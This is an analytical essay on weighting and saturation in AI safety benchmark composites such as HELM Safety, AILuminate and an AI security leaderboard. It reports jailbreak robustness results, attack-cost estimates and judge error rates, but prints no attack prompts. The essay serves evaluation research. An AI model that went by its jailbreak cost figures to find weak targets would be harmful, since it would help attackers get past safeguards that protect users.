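*Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) describes entropy weighting as giving more weight to criteria whose values vary more. The calculation has three steps:

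1. Divide each model's score on a test by the sum of all the models' scores on it, which gives shares p₁ to p_M.
2. Calculate the entropy, E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_M ln p_M) / ln M. It equals 1 when all the models have the same score.
3. Give each test a weight proportional to 1 − E.

CRITIC, short for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", also rewards variation, and it favours tests that disagree with the others. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) sets out the procedure, which begins with min-max rescaling to a scale from 0 to 1. Each test's weight is then proportional to

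C_j = s_j × the sum over the other tests k of (1 − r_jk)

where s_j is the standard deviation of the rescaled scores and r_jk is the correlation between tests j and k.

The next table shows the weights each method gives the five HELM Safety tests, including entropy weights computed from the same results written as failure rates.

| Test | Entropy, pass rates | Entropy, failure rates | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
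| HarmBench | 98% | 19% | 16% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.8% | 46% | 19% |
| BBQ | 0.4% | 9% | 23% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.2% | 20% | 16% |
| XSTest | 0.2% | 6% | 26% |

Both methods are supposed to favour tests with more variation, yet entropy gives HarmBench nearly all the weight and CRITIC gives it the least. The difference comes from min-max rescaling, which stretches XSTest's range of four points and HarmBench's range of 58 points to the same length, so their standard deviations become similar (0.30 and 0.37). Most of the remaining difference in weight comes from the correlations, and XSTest gets the highest weight because it correlates least with the other tests. Some of that low correlation reflects useful information, since XSTest measures needless refusals, but noise also lowers correlations, and XSTest has the highest noise share of the five tests. If the builder applies the CRITIC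 weights to the rescaled scores, Gemini overtakes Claude, by 0.72 to 0.71.

CRITIC has the same sudden switch as z-scores. When every model has the same score on a test, the range is zero. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) then sets all the rescaled values to zero, so the test has no spread and gets no weight. If one of six models then gives a single unsafe answer, the rescaled scores become five ones and a zero, with a standard deviation of 0.373, slightly higher than HarmBench's.

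Entropy weights depend on how much scores vary relative to their average, so they change when pass rates are converted to failure rates. SimpleSafetyTests gets less than 1% of the weight when its scores are pass rates, which are nearly equal, but 46% when they are failure rates, which range from 0 to 0.08 around an average of 0.023. A test with scores near the floor also gets a very high weight, because small differences are large relative to a low average. In the earlier example of five models that solved 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 of 50 tasks, 1 − E is 0.35, compared with 0.03 for HarmBench pass rates, even though chance alone could explain the five models' results.

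Computing weights from the data makes more sense for choosing among a few designs whose properties an engineer can measure accurately. Calling such weights objective is misleading for a safety score, because they replace an explicit judgement about which harms matter with a choice of formula, and they change whenever someone adds a model.

### Benefit of the doubt

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each model its own weights, chosen to make its score as high as possible. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, use it to rate how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. For a model o, the method solves

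maximise w₁x₁ₒ + … + w_k x_kₒ, with every weight at least zero and no model scoring above 1 under the same weights

Economists developed this method to compare countries' economic performance, where governments may reasonably have different priorities and no fixed set of weights is obviously right. Its known weakness is that a unit can get the maximum score by putting all its weight on the measure where it does best. Seven of the 39 organisations in the index had perfect scores, and several of those relied almost entirely on one measure. Wong and colleagues therefore also compare each organisation with random subsets of the others. This makes the scores less sensitive to outliers, but an organisation can still give its weak points no weight.

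Saturated tests make that weakness much worse. GPT-5 and Claude each score 1.00 if all the weight goes on SimpleSafetyTests, as does Gemini if it all goes on AnthropicRedTeam. Solving the problem for the other three gives 0.996 for Llama, 0.985 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.980 for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to roughly 60% of HarmBench's requests. The imaginary seventh model, which matched GPT-5 on everything except SimpleSafetyTests, where it complied with half the requests, would also score 1.00.

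The builder of a composite score can prevent the worst of this by setting a minimum weight for every test, but choosing that minimum requires the judgement that the method was meant to avoid. The analogy with countries is also weak, because a country may have good reasons to put employment ahead of inflation, but a developer has no similar justification for deciding that its model's help with cybercrime shouldn't count.

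The final table compares these rules with the raw mean and z-scores. GPT-5 comes first or ties for first under every method, so the last column shows which of the six models comes second.

| Rule | Test near the ceiling | Test near the floor | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | Little influence | Little influence | Claude |
| Mean z-score | Small gaps enlarged | Small gaps enlarged | Claude, by 0.004 |
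| Mean win rate | Small gaps count as full wins | Small gaps count as full wins | Claude |
| Geometric mean of pass rates | Little influence | Gaps enlarged; one zero makes the composite zero | Claude |
| Mean log-odds | Gaps enlarged; infinite at 1 | Gaps enlarged; infinite at 0 | Claude or Gemini, depending on the correction |
| Entropy weights, pass rates | Almost no weight | Very high weight | Claude |
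| CRITIC weights | Small gaps enlarged; more weight if the test disagrees with others | Same as at the ceiling | Gemini |
| Benefit of the doubt | Every model at the top can score 1.00 | A model can ignore a test it fails | Claude and Gemini tie with GPT-5 |

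## How rankings and incentives shift as models improve

HarmBench's 82% share of the variance in the November 2025 HELM Safety composite applies only to those six models. A test that every model fails has little effective weight. It gains weight when some models begin to pass and loses it again once all of them pass, even if the formula stays the same.

### A safety ranking that becomes a helpfulness ranking

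Suppose a composite is the plain average of two pass rates, one for refusing harmful requests and one for giving helpful answers to ordinary questions. Four developers each enter a model. Models A and B are careful, while C and D are two units lower on the underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. A and C score 0.80 on helpfulness, and B and D score 0.70. With each new generation, all four developers raise the tendency to refuse by two units and leave helpfulness as it was. The logistic curve with a = 1 then gives these results:

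| Generation | Harm test, A and B | Harm test, C and D | Effective weight of harm test | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 14% | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 83% | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 96% | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 83% | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 14% | A, C, B, D |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.3% | A, C, B, D |

The two tests are uncorrelated here, so the harm test's effective weight is d² / (d² + 0.10²), where d is the gap between the careful and careless models' scores on that test and 0.10 is their gap in helpfulness. Only d changes, while the gap in the underlying tendency stays the same.

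In generation 5, C complies with 4.7% of harmful requests and B with 0.7%, yet C ranks higher on the composite because its ten-point lead in helpfulness outweighs its four-point deficit on the harm test. By then, safety affects the ranking only when models have similar helpfulness scores.

### HELM Safety at three dates

Real developers improve at different rates, so the pattern is less regular. The Future of Life Institute retrieved the following HELM Safety scores on May 31, 2026, the day before Stanford CRFM closed the leaderboards to new evaluations. Meta's model had no result.

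| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
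| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The next table compares the effective weights with those for the Future of Life Institute's June and November 2025 tables. The 2026 column omits Gemini because Gemini's mean excludes the BBQ score.

| Test | June 2025 (6 models) | November 2025 (6 models) | May 2026 (7 models) |
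|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86% | 82% | 33% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| BBQ | 4% | 5% | 48% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| XSTest | 2% | 0.5% | 8% |

BBQ's share of the variance rose from a twentieth to nearly half, but the increase may have little to do with prejudice in the models. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is probably a scoring error. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 in one generation, and xAI's fell from 0.94 to 0.63. If scoring errors caused those drops too, a software fault is now the largest influence on the composite safety score.

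A fairer comparison leaves out BBQ and includes only the five companies that appear in all three tables: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. HarmBench's effective weight is then 89% in June 2025, 86% in November 2025 and 51% in May 2026. From November to May, the five models' average HarmBench score rose from 0.68 to 0.88 and its spread fell from 0.23 to 0.11, as expected when a test nears its ceiling.

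Over the same six months, XSTest's weight rose from 1% to 36%, mainly because Google's score fell from 0.99 to 0.75. Saturation can't explain that increase. With so few models, one company's bad result can affect a benchmark's weight more than the general trend does.

The composite scores show the same uneven movement. In Stanford HAI's chart of HELM Safety averages, the standard deviation is about 0.09 for models released in 2024 and 0.04 for those released in 2025. It is back up to about 0.10 for the seven models in the May 2026 calculation, largely because of BBQ.

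The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators mostly the same from one edition to the next so that readers can follow each company's progress, but the influence of each test on the composite can still change. A company could fall behind on this composite in 2026 for reasons that would hardly have affected its position in 2025. These tables cover only the companies in the index, but Stanford CRFM (2025) keeps test-by-test results from earlier HELM Safety releases online, so researchers could repeat the calculation for many more models.

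### What one weak model does to the weights

GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, where six of the other seven models scored at least 0.90. GLM's score is close to that of a model that refuses everything, but needless refusals alone can't explain its 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, so a technical fault is possible too.

When a model joins a group of M others, the variance of a test becomes

new variance = M / (M + 1) × [ old variance + d² / (M + 1) ]

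where d is the distance between the new model's score and the old mean. Because d is squared, a single outlier can contribute more than all the other models together. The seven other models' XSTest scores have a spread of 0.07. GLM is 0.45 below their mean, and including it raises the spread to 0.16.

In the composite without BBQ, adding GLM to the seven models raises XSTest's effective weight from 12% to 39% and lowers HarmBench's from 67% to 40%, although no model's HarmBench score changes.

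Under a raw mean, adding GLM does not change the other seven models' scores or order. The new weights describe the larger group correctly, but they add no information about how Claude compares with GPT. Keeping an old, weak model on a leaderboard would therefore make a saturated test look influential, even though the test would separate the leaders no better than before.

Under z-scores, an extra model changes the exchange rates themselves. One XSTest point offsets 2.5 HarmBench points without GLM, and only 1.0 with it.

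Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a related effect on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. They study how many distinct ways models differ from one another on a benchmark, using a quantity they call effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction in which the agents differ. The measure equals 1 if a single direction accounts for all the variance and K if K directions contribute equally. It fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25% to 66%. Adding one randomly chosen early agent to the later group raised the measure again in 86% of trials. It did not fall on 70 tasks where the variance of the results had stayed nearly constant, so much of the original fall was probably a ceiling effect.

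Effective weights can drift because of changing correlations between tests as well as ceilings. Sha and Zhao also sorted 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by composite score and examined them 500 at a time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then recovered to 2.52 among the best. The decline persisted after they gave every test the same variance within each group, which means that the correlations between tests had changed. Z-scoring the tests would therefore not keep the effective weights steady either.

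### How easily the leader changes

The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six tests and recalculated the ranking each time. A setting in the method controls how unequal the weights are.

| Random weights | Trials in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
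| Moderately varied | 19% |
| Every combination equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two tests | 63% |

When every combination was equally likely, 23 different models reached first place. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics test.

They also dropped MMLU-Pro, a test whose ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from another test, BBH. The leader fell to fourth, but the overall order was fairly stable (Kendall's tau was 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Although 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, 100 places is only about 2% of the list.

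The same exercise on the May 2026 HELM Safety scores, again without Gemini, gives a similar result. If every combination of the five weights is equally likely, Qwen loses first place about 29% of the time, usually to GPT-5.5. Dropping XSTest also puts GPT-5.5 first. Qwen leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.4 points on the composite.

Sha and Zhao blame the fragility of rankings on redundant tests, which count the same ability twice. That can't be the whole explanation, because tests that agree perfectly would give the same ranking under any weights. Their own theorem makes this clear. For two standardized tests with correlation ρ, the best that a composite can do is to have a correlation of

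√( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

with both of them, which it achieves with equal weights. Any other positive weights bring it closer to one test and further from the other. The limit is 0.99 when ρ is 0.96, so the choice of weights hardly matters. It is 0.71 when the tests are unrelated. In a subset of 188 models, a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of −0.64, for which the limit is 0.42. (Across all 4,576 models the same two tests had a positive correlation, about 0.5.)

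The weights matter more when models rank differently on different tests. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the order of the models varied between tasks, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant. This is a problem for safety scores because their builders deliberately choose tests of different risks, and a composite of near-identical refusal tests would be more stable but less useful.

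### Where a developer gains the most

A developer who wants a higher composite has more to gain from working on tests where scores can still move. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.68 on HarmBench and 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests. On the logistic curve with a = 1, a one-unit improvement on HarmBench would add 3.4 points to the model's composite, while the same improvement on SimpleSafetyTests would add 0.25 points.

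For the leading models, the remaining gains are on other tests. GPT-5.5 is missing a total of 0.13 points across the five tests, and 0.06 of that is on XSTest. Its developer can therefore gain more by reducing needless refusals, which XSTest measures, than by improving on any other single test. Reducing needless refusals is useful, but the same scoring method can also reward a developer for making a model less safe.

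Suppose the helpfulness test in the invented example also follows a logistic curve with a = 1. In generation 5, model B's developer finds a way to raise its helpfulness by one unit while lowering its tendency to refuse harmful requests by one unit. Its helpfulness score rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and its harm test score falls from 0.993 to 0.982. B moves from third place to first, although it now complies with nearly three times as many harmful requests.

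The HELM scores don't show that any developer has made this trade. Google's results moved the other way. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the HarmBench score rose by 22 points and the XSTest score fell by 24, so the two changes almost cancel out in the composite. More refusals alone don't explain these changes, because the SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam scores also fell. Developers also care about customers, lawsuits and other benchmarks, so any one composite may influence them only weakly.

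### Choosing weights with the developer's response in mind

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how someone should weight benchmark questions, or items, when a developer will respond to the weights. They adapt an economic model of employment contracts, in which an employer rewards a worker for several tasks but measures performance on each one imperfectly. The model has four steps:

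1. The benchmark's designer announces a score that is a weighted sum of the items, with weights v.
2. The developer puts effort e into activities such as pretraining or fine-tuning. Item scores are y = Ae + noise, where the matrix A records how much each activity improves each item and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Effort costs ½eᵀCe.
3. The developer maximizes the expected score, minus the cost of effort, minus a penalty for risk of (r/2)vᵀΣv. The best choice is e = C⁻¹Aᵀv, which raises the item scores by Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ.
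4. The designer values the items according to w and chooses v to maximize wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv. These terms are the value of the improvement, the cost of the effort and the burden of the risk.

The solution is

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

With a single item it simplifies to

v = w × x / (x + rs)

where x is how easily effort improves the item and s is the variance of the noise. If x is 4 and rs is 1, the item gets 80% of the weight that its value alone would justify. If x is 0.25, it gets 20%. An item earns weight by being valuable, improvable and precisely measured.

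Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard collection of knowledge and reasoning questions. They took values from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or assist with. To estimate the cost of improvement, they used a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained with different amounts of data. For noise, they compared eight training runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting points. They reported four findings:

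- Only 6% of the questions' links to work activities, as weighted for automation, were to activities where workers welcomed both kinds of AI involvement. Between 27% and 29% were to activities where workers wanted little or none.
- For every mathematics question, at least one general-knowledge question did better on both measures of value.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve 50% of the questions. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35% and pretraining for 14%. Equal weights would therefore push developers toward whatever fine-tuning can fix.
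- HellaSwag, whose wrong answers are designed to fool weak models, had about three times as much noise as MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

These results concern small models and are not direct evidence about safety. The survey measures only workers' preferences, and Haupt and colleagues state that it leaves out safety risks to others. They also do not calculate the best weights, even for their own items.

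The formula itself can still be applied to a saturated safety test. On a logistic curve, improvability is proportional to p²(1 − p)², and the sampling variance is p(1 − p) / n. If c is the cost of effort, the single-item weight becomes

v = w × k / (1 + k), where k = n a² p(1 − p) / (rc)

This has the same form as the formula for reliability, and it approaches zero at both ends of the scale. A designer who used it would let a saturated test lose weight, whereas z-scoring would restore that weight.

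That conclusion depends on what w measures. In the model, society values each point of score equally. If society instead values the underlying trait, w grows as p approaches 1, and the best weight rises toward a limit that is higher for tests with more prompts. Whether a saturated safety test should get less weight or more therefore depends on how much the last few failures matter, which is a judgement that can't be calculated from the scores.

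Training a model to refuse more often can also raise its HarmBench score while lowering its XSTest score, which makes the corresponding entry of M negative. The full formula allows for this, unlike the single-item version, so a designer would need to estimate how each kind of training affects every test before setting any weights.

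## Harder tests, larger tests and open-ended scales

Z-scores, win rates and the other combining rules all use the same test results, so none of them can recover a difference that doesn't show up in those results. A builder can instead change the tests by writing harder prompts, using more prompts, or choosing a scale without a maximum.

### Harder prompts

A harder test has a higher b on the logistic curve. This moves strong models from the flat top of the curve towards the steep middle, where the same difference in the underlying trait produces a larger difference in score.

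In a 2024 comparison, for example, Kaiyom and colleagues applied an automated attack to HarmBench's prompts. The last column of the table converts each drop into log-odds, as a measure of the underlying trait.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 1.76 |
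| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | 1.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 | 0.58 |

The three best models on ordinary prompts scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on those prompts and between 0.60 and 0.88 on adversarial ones. They lost similar amounts of log-odds, so for them the attack worked much like a simple increase in difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3 Haiku hardly changed in log-odds (1.59 on ordinary prompts, 1.47 on adversarial ones), but it grew from 7 points to 25 because the ordinary scores were too close to the maximum to show most of the gap.

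Sonnet's lead accounts for nearly all of the new spread among the three models. Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo are still only two points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce on HarmBench's few hundred prompts.

Across all nine models, the standard deviation rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, because the weaker models were already in the middle of the curve. The order also changed, with GPT-4o mini moving from fourth to second and GPT-4 Turbo falling from third to sixth. If the attack had only made the test harder, every model would have lost about the same log-odds, but the losses ranged from 0.45 to 1.96. Resisting this attack is therefore partly a different ability from refusing a plain request, so swapping one test for the other changes what the composite measures.

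More recent tests give mixed results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models on standard benchmarks and under 30 kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. It applied each jailbreak to 100 harmful requests. The "worst case" column shows the share of requests on which a model withstood all 30 jailbreaks.

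| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |

The attacks halved the average score but did not widen the range, which was 25 points before and 23 after. This is mostly because Grok went from a distant last place to second. Among the other four models, the range doubled from 11 points to 23.

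The worst-case column is a poor basis for ranking because the test is too hard. Every model scores near the floor, and GPT-5.2 leads Grok by two requests out of 100. By the binomial formula, sampling noise accounts for about 40% of the variance in that column. The scores are still alarming as a measure of absolute safety, since someone who tried all 30 attacks would nearly always succeed.

The industry consortium MLCommons ran a larger experiment with its AILuminate benchmark. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight systems on 1,200 prompts, then applied publicly known jailbreak tactics to the same prompts. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and no system did better under attack. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 systems fell at least one grade on AILuminate's five-grade scale, six of them fell two,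 and none finished above "Good". The harder test therefore left at most three grades in use, so any extra spread in the scores may not appear in the grades.

An adversarial score is itself a composite, and AILuminate weights every tactic in it equally. Goel and colleagues found that the tactics had very different effects. The least effective barely changed the average, while each of the others cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points. A tactic that fails against every system adds as little to the ranking as a test that every system passes, and including many such tactics makes every system look more resilient. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend critically on which tactics they chose.

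Automated judges also make more mistakes on difficult material. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges, and each was wrong at least 29% of the time on either safe or unsafe answers. If a judge passes a share u of unsafe answers and fails a share v of safe ones, then

observed gap = (1 − u − v) × true gap

provided that the error rates are the same for every model. The candidate with the lowest combined error passed 17% of unsafe answers and failed 30% of safe ones. It would shrink a true gap of ten points to about five, cancelling much of the spread that harder prompts are meant to restore.

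### Larger tests

A larger test leaves the scores where they are and reduces the noise. To compare pass rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Pass rates of 97% and 99% give 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.0004, or about 765.

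| Pass rates | Prompts per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 97% and 99% | 765 | 23 and 8 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 99.7% and 99.9% | 7,800 | 23 and 8 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

A test's ability to distinguish two models depends on how many failures it records. If one model fails three times as often as the other, detecting the difference takes about 31 failures in total, whether each model is given 765 prompts or 7,800. When both models' failure rates fall tenfold, the test needs ten times as many prompts to detect the same ratio.

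With 100 prompts, SimpleSafetyTests would detect a difference between true pass rates of 97% and 99% only about 17% of the time.

Several complications change these numbers:

- If both models answer the same prompts, the errors partly cancel. Wang's results on tests of correctness suggest that this could halve the number of prompts.
- Related prompts add less information than independent ones. If they triple the standard error, as Miller found on one reading test, the builder needs nine times as many.
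- Comparing every pair among ten models means 45 comparisons. A standard correction for that many chances of a false alarm roughly doubles the requirement.
- A judge that wrongly fails 1% of safe answers raises the requirement for 99.7% against 99.9% from 7,800 prompts to about 47,000, because its mistakes swamp the real failures.

The last problem takes little work to solve. On a test of 7,800 prompts, such a judge would flag roughly 90 to 100 answers per model, few enough for people to read them all and discard any flagged by mistake.

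Over a million harmful requests, a gap of 0.2 percentage points means 2,000 more unsafe answers. A model that answers 99.7% of the requests safely gives 3,000 unsafe answers, and one that answers 99.9% safely gives 1,000. People can also repeat a request. If each attempt were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 26% of the time against the first model and 10% against the second.

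HELM Safety could have used more of the existing prompts in two of its tests. Kaiyom and colleagues list 58,492 questions in the full BBQ and 38,961 conversations in AnthropicRedTeam, but the leaderboard uses about 1,000 of each. Running more of them costs money, and because BBQ generates its questions from templates, adding more would improve precision less than adding the same number of independently written questions. SimpleSafetyTests has no unused prompts, so enlarging it would require writing thousands of new ones and checking that each is plainly harmful.

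Measuring a saturated test more precisely does not give it more influence on a raw average. Even a perfectly measured gap of 0.2 points on one of five tests would change a HELM-style composite by only 0.0004, which disappears in rounding. Larger tests are more useful to someone who reads each test separately or who plans to standardize the scores, because standardizing enlarges small differences and larger tests ensure that those differences are real.

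### Scales without a ceiling

A pass rate stops at 100%, but the effort needed to make a model fail has no upper limit. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a leaderboard based on this idea in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. They used 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model. An experienced tester put together another 500.

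| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The headline cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Its range is far wider than that of any pass rate in HELM Safety. The difference between $58 and $278 is also easier to interpret than a difference of a few points on an index.

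The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. In their appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate that breaking the same model in the same domain costs $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming that one is reliable, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The highest of these estimates is about 40 times the lowest. But Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest in every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. All the figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real prices.

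The main difficulty is measuring models at the top of the scale. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could calculate only a lower bound on their robustness. They used a standard statistical result: if none of N random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all such candidates would. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is about three in a thousand. The lower bound depends mainly on how long the testers searched, and raising it tenfold would take about ten times as many candidates.

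FAR.AI's budget therefore sets a ceiling on the leaderboard. If one of the two leaders cost $15,000 to break and the other cost $1.5 million, they would still appear tied. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the results can't show whether either company has improved. The bound applies only to the kind of search Timm and colleagues ran, which left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They expect those attacks to work better against the strongest models.

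All four models hit the bound in biology, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because the judge may be partly responsible. When Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in that domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would typically register as working on only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Detection was still possible, since the expert search found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

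Costs are also awkward to include in a composite. In a plain average, thousands of dollars would overwhelm any pass rate. Z-scores of the raw dollars would put Grok and Gemini almost level, at about −1.02 and −0.98, despite the fivefold difference in cost. Taking logarithms first separates them, at −1.30 and −0.65, but the builder still has to enter some number for the two leaders, and using the bound treats "at least $14,000" as a measurement. Like HarmBench, this scale needs a companion test of needless refusals.

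### Which designs last longer

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the saturated benchmarks among their 60 from the rest. In a statistical model that included the features together, a benchmark's age and test set size had the most consistent associations with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, and older tests tended to be more saturated.

Part of the size effect comes from the index itself, which divides the gap between the leading models by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. If two benchmarks had identical scores but one had 16 times as many questions, the larger one's standard error would be half as large. A saturation index of 0.78 on the smaller test would be 0.37 on the larger one, moving it from the "high" band to "moderate".

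Several popular safeguards made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Benchmarks with hidden test sets were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.
- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks that require written answers did no better than the 28 with a closed format such as multiple choice.
- **Avoiding templates.** Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the others.
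- **More languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, have remained unsaturated for years. This is the most encouraging result for a safety tester, but it is far from proof that expert authorship slows saturation, because benchmarks written in different ways also differed significantly in age. Experts may also write harder questions.

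Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular replacement of questions, and published measures of uncertainty. However, replacing questions doesn't guarantee a clear gap between the leading models. LiveBench replaces its questions, and its scores are still tightly grouped.

### Broken comparisons and new weights

A new test makes earlier scores hard to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 0.91 to 0.63 would look like a serious decline to a reader who didn't know the prompts had changed. No formula can convert the old scores, because the nine models' scores fell by anywhere from 10% to 56%. The builder has to run the old models on the new test, which becomes impossible once their developers withdraw them.

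Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by rescoring their ordinary prompts with the new judge, then reporting the difference between ordinary and adversarial results. But this difference has its own floor effect. Systems gave safe answers to only 59% of ordinary prompts about sexual content, the lowest figure for any hazard. That hazard also had the smallest drop under attack, 6 points compared with an average of 20. A system that already gives many unsafe answers has fewer safe answers to lose, so a small drop could be mistaken for resilience.

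Harder tests also change the effective weights. In Kaiyom and colleagues' comparison, the adversarial prompts multiplied the variance of the three leading models' HarmBench scores by 12. If a composite averaged ordinary HarmBench with an unrelated test of equal variance, each would have an effective weight of 50%. Switching to the adversarial version would raise HarmBench's effective weight to 92% without any change in the formula.

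Ma and colleagues made three of their five standard benchmarks harder by removing prompts that an open-source Qwen model found easy. After filtering, scores on one of them, BBQ, ranged from 45% to 99%. BBQ's effective weight is 27% among all five models but 90% without Grok, so this single test of social bias almost entirely determines how far apart the other four are. The filtering may have been unfair to Qwen3-VL, which scored 45%, because removing the prompts that one model handles well leaves the ones it fails, and closely related models are likely to fail them too. Qwen3-VL tied for first place on both unfiltered benchmarks.

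In the November 2025 HELM Safety results, HarmBench already had an effective weight of 82%, so making only HarmBench harder would probably have left the other four tests with even less influence. To restore some balance, Stanford would have had to make those four harder. Choosing which tests to replace is therefore a way of choosing weights, and a builder who does it after seeing the scores can favour a particular model without changing the formula. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark when designing it, which would make such favouritism more difficult.

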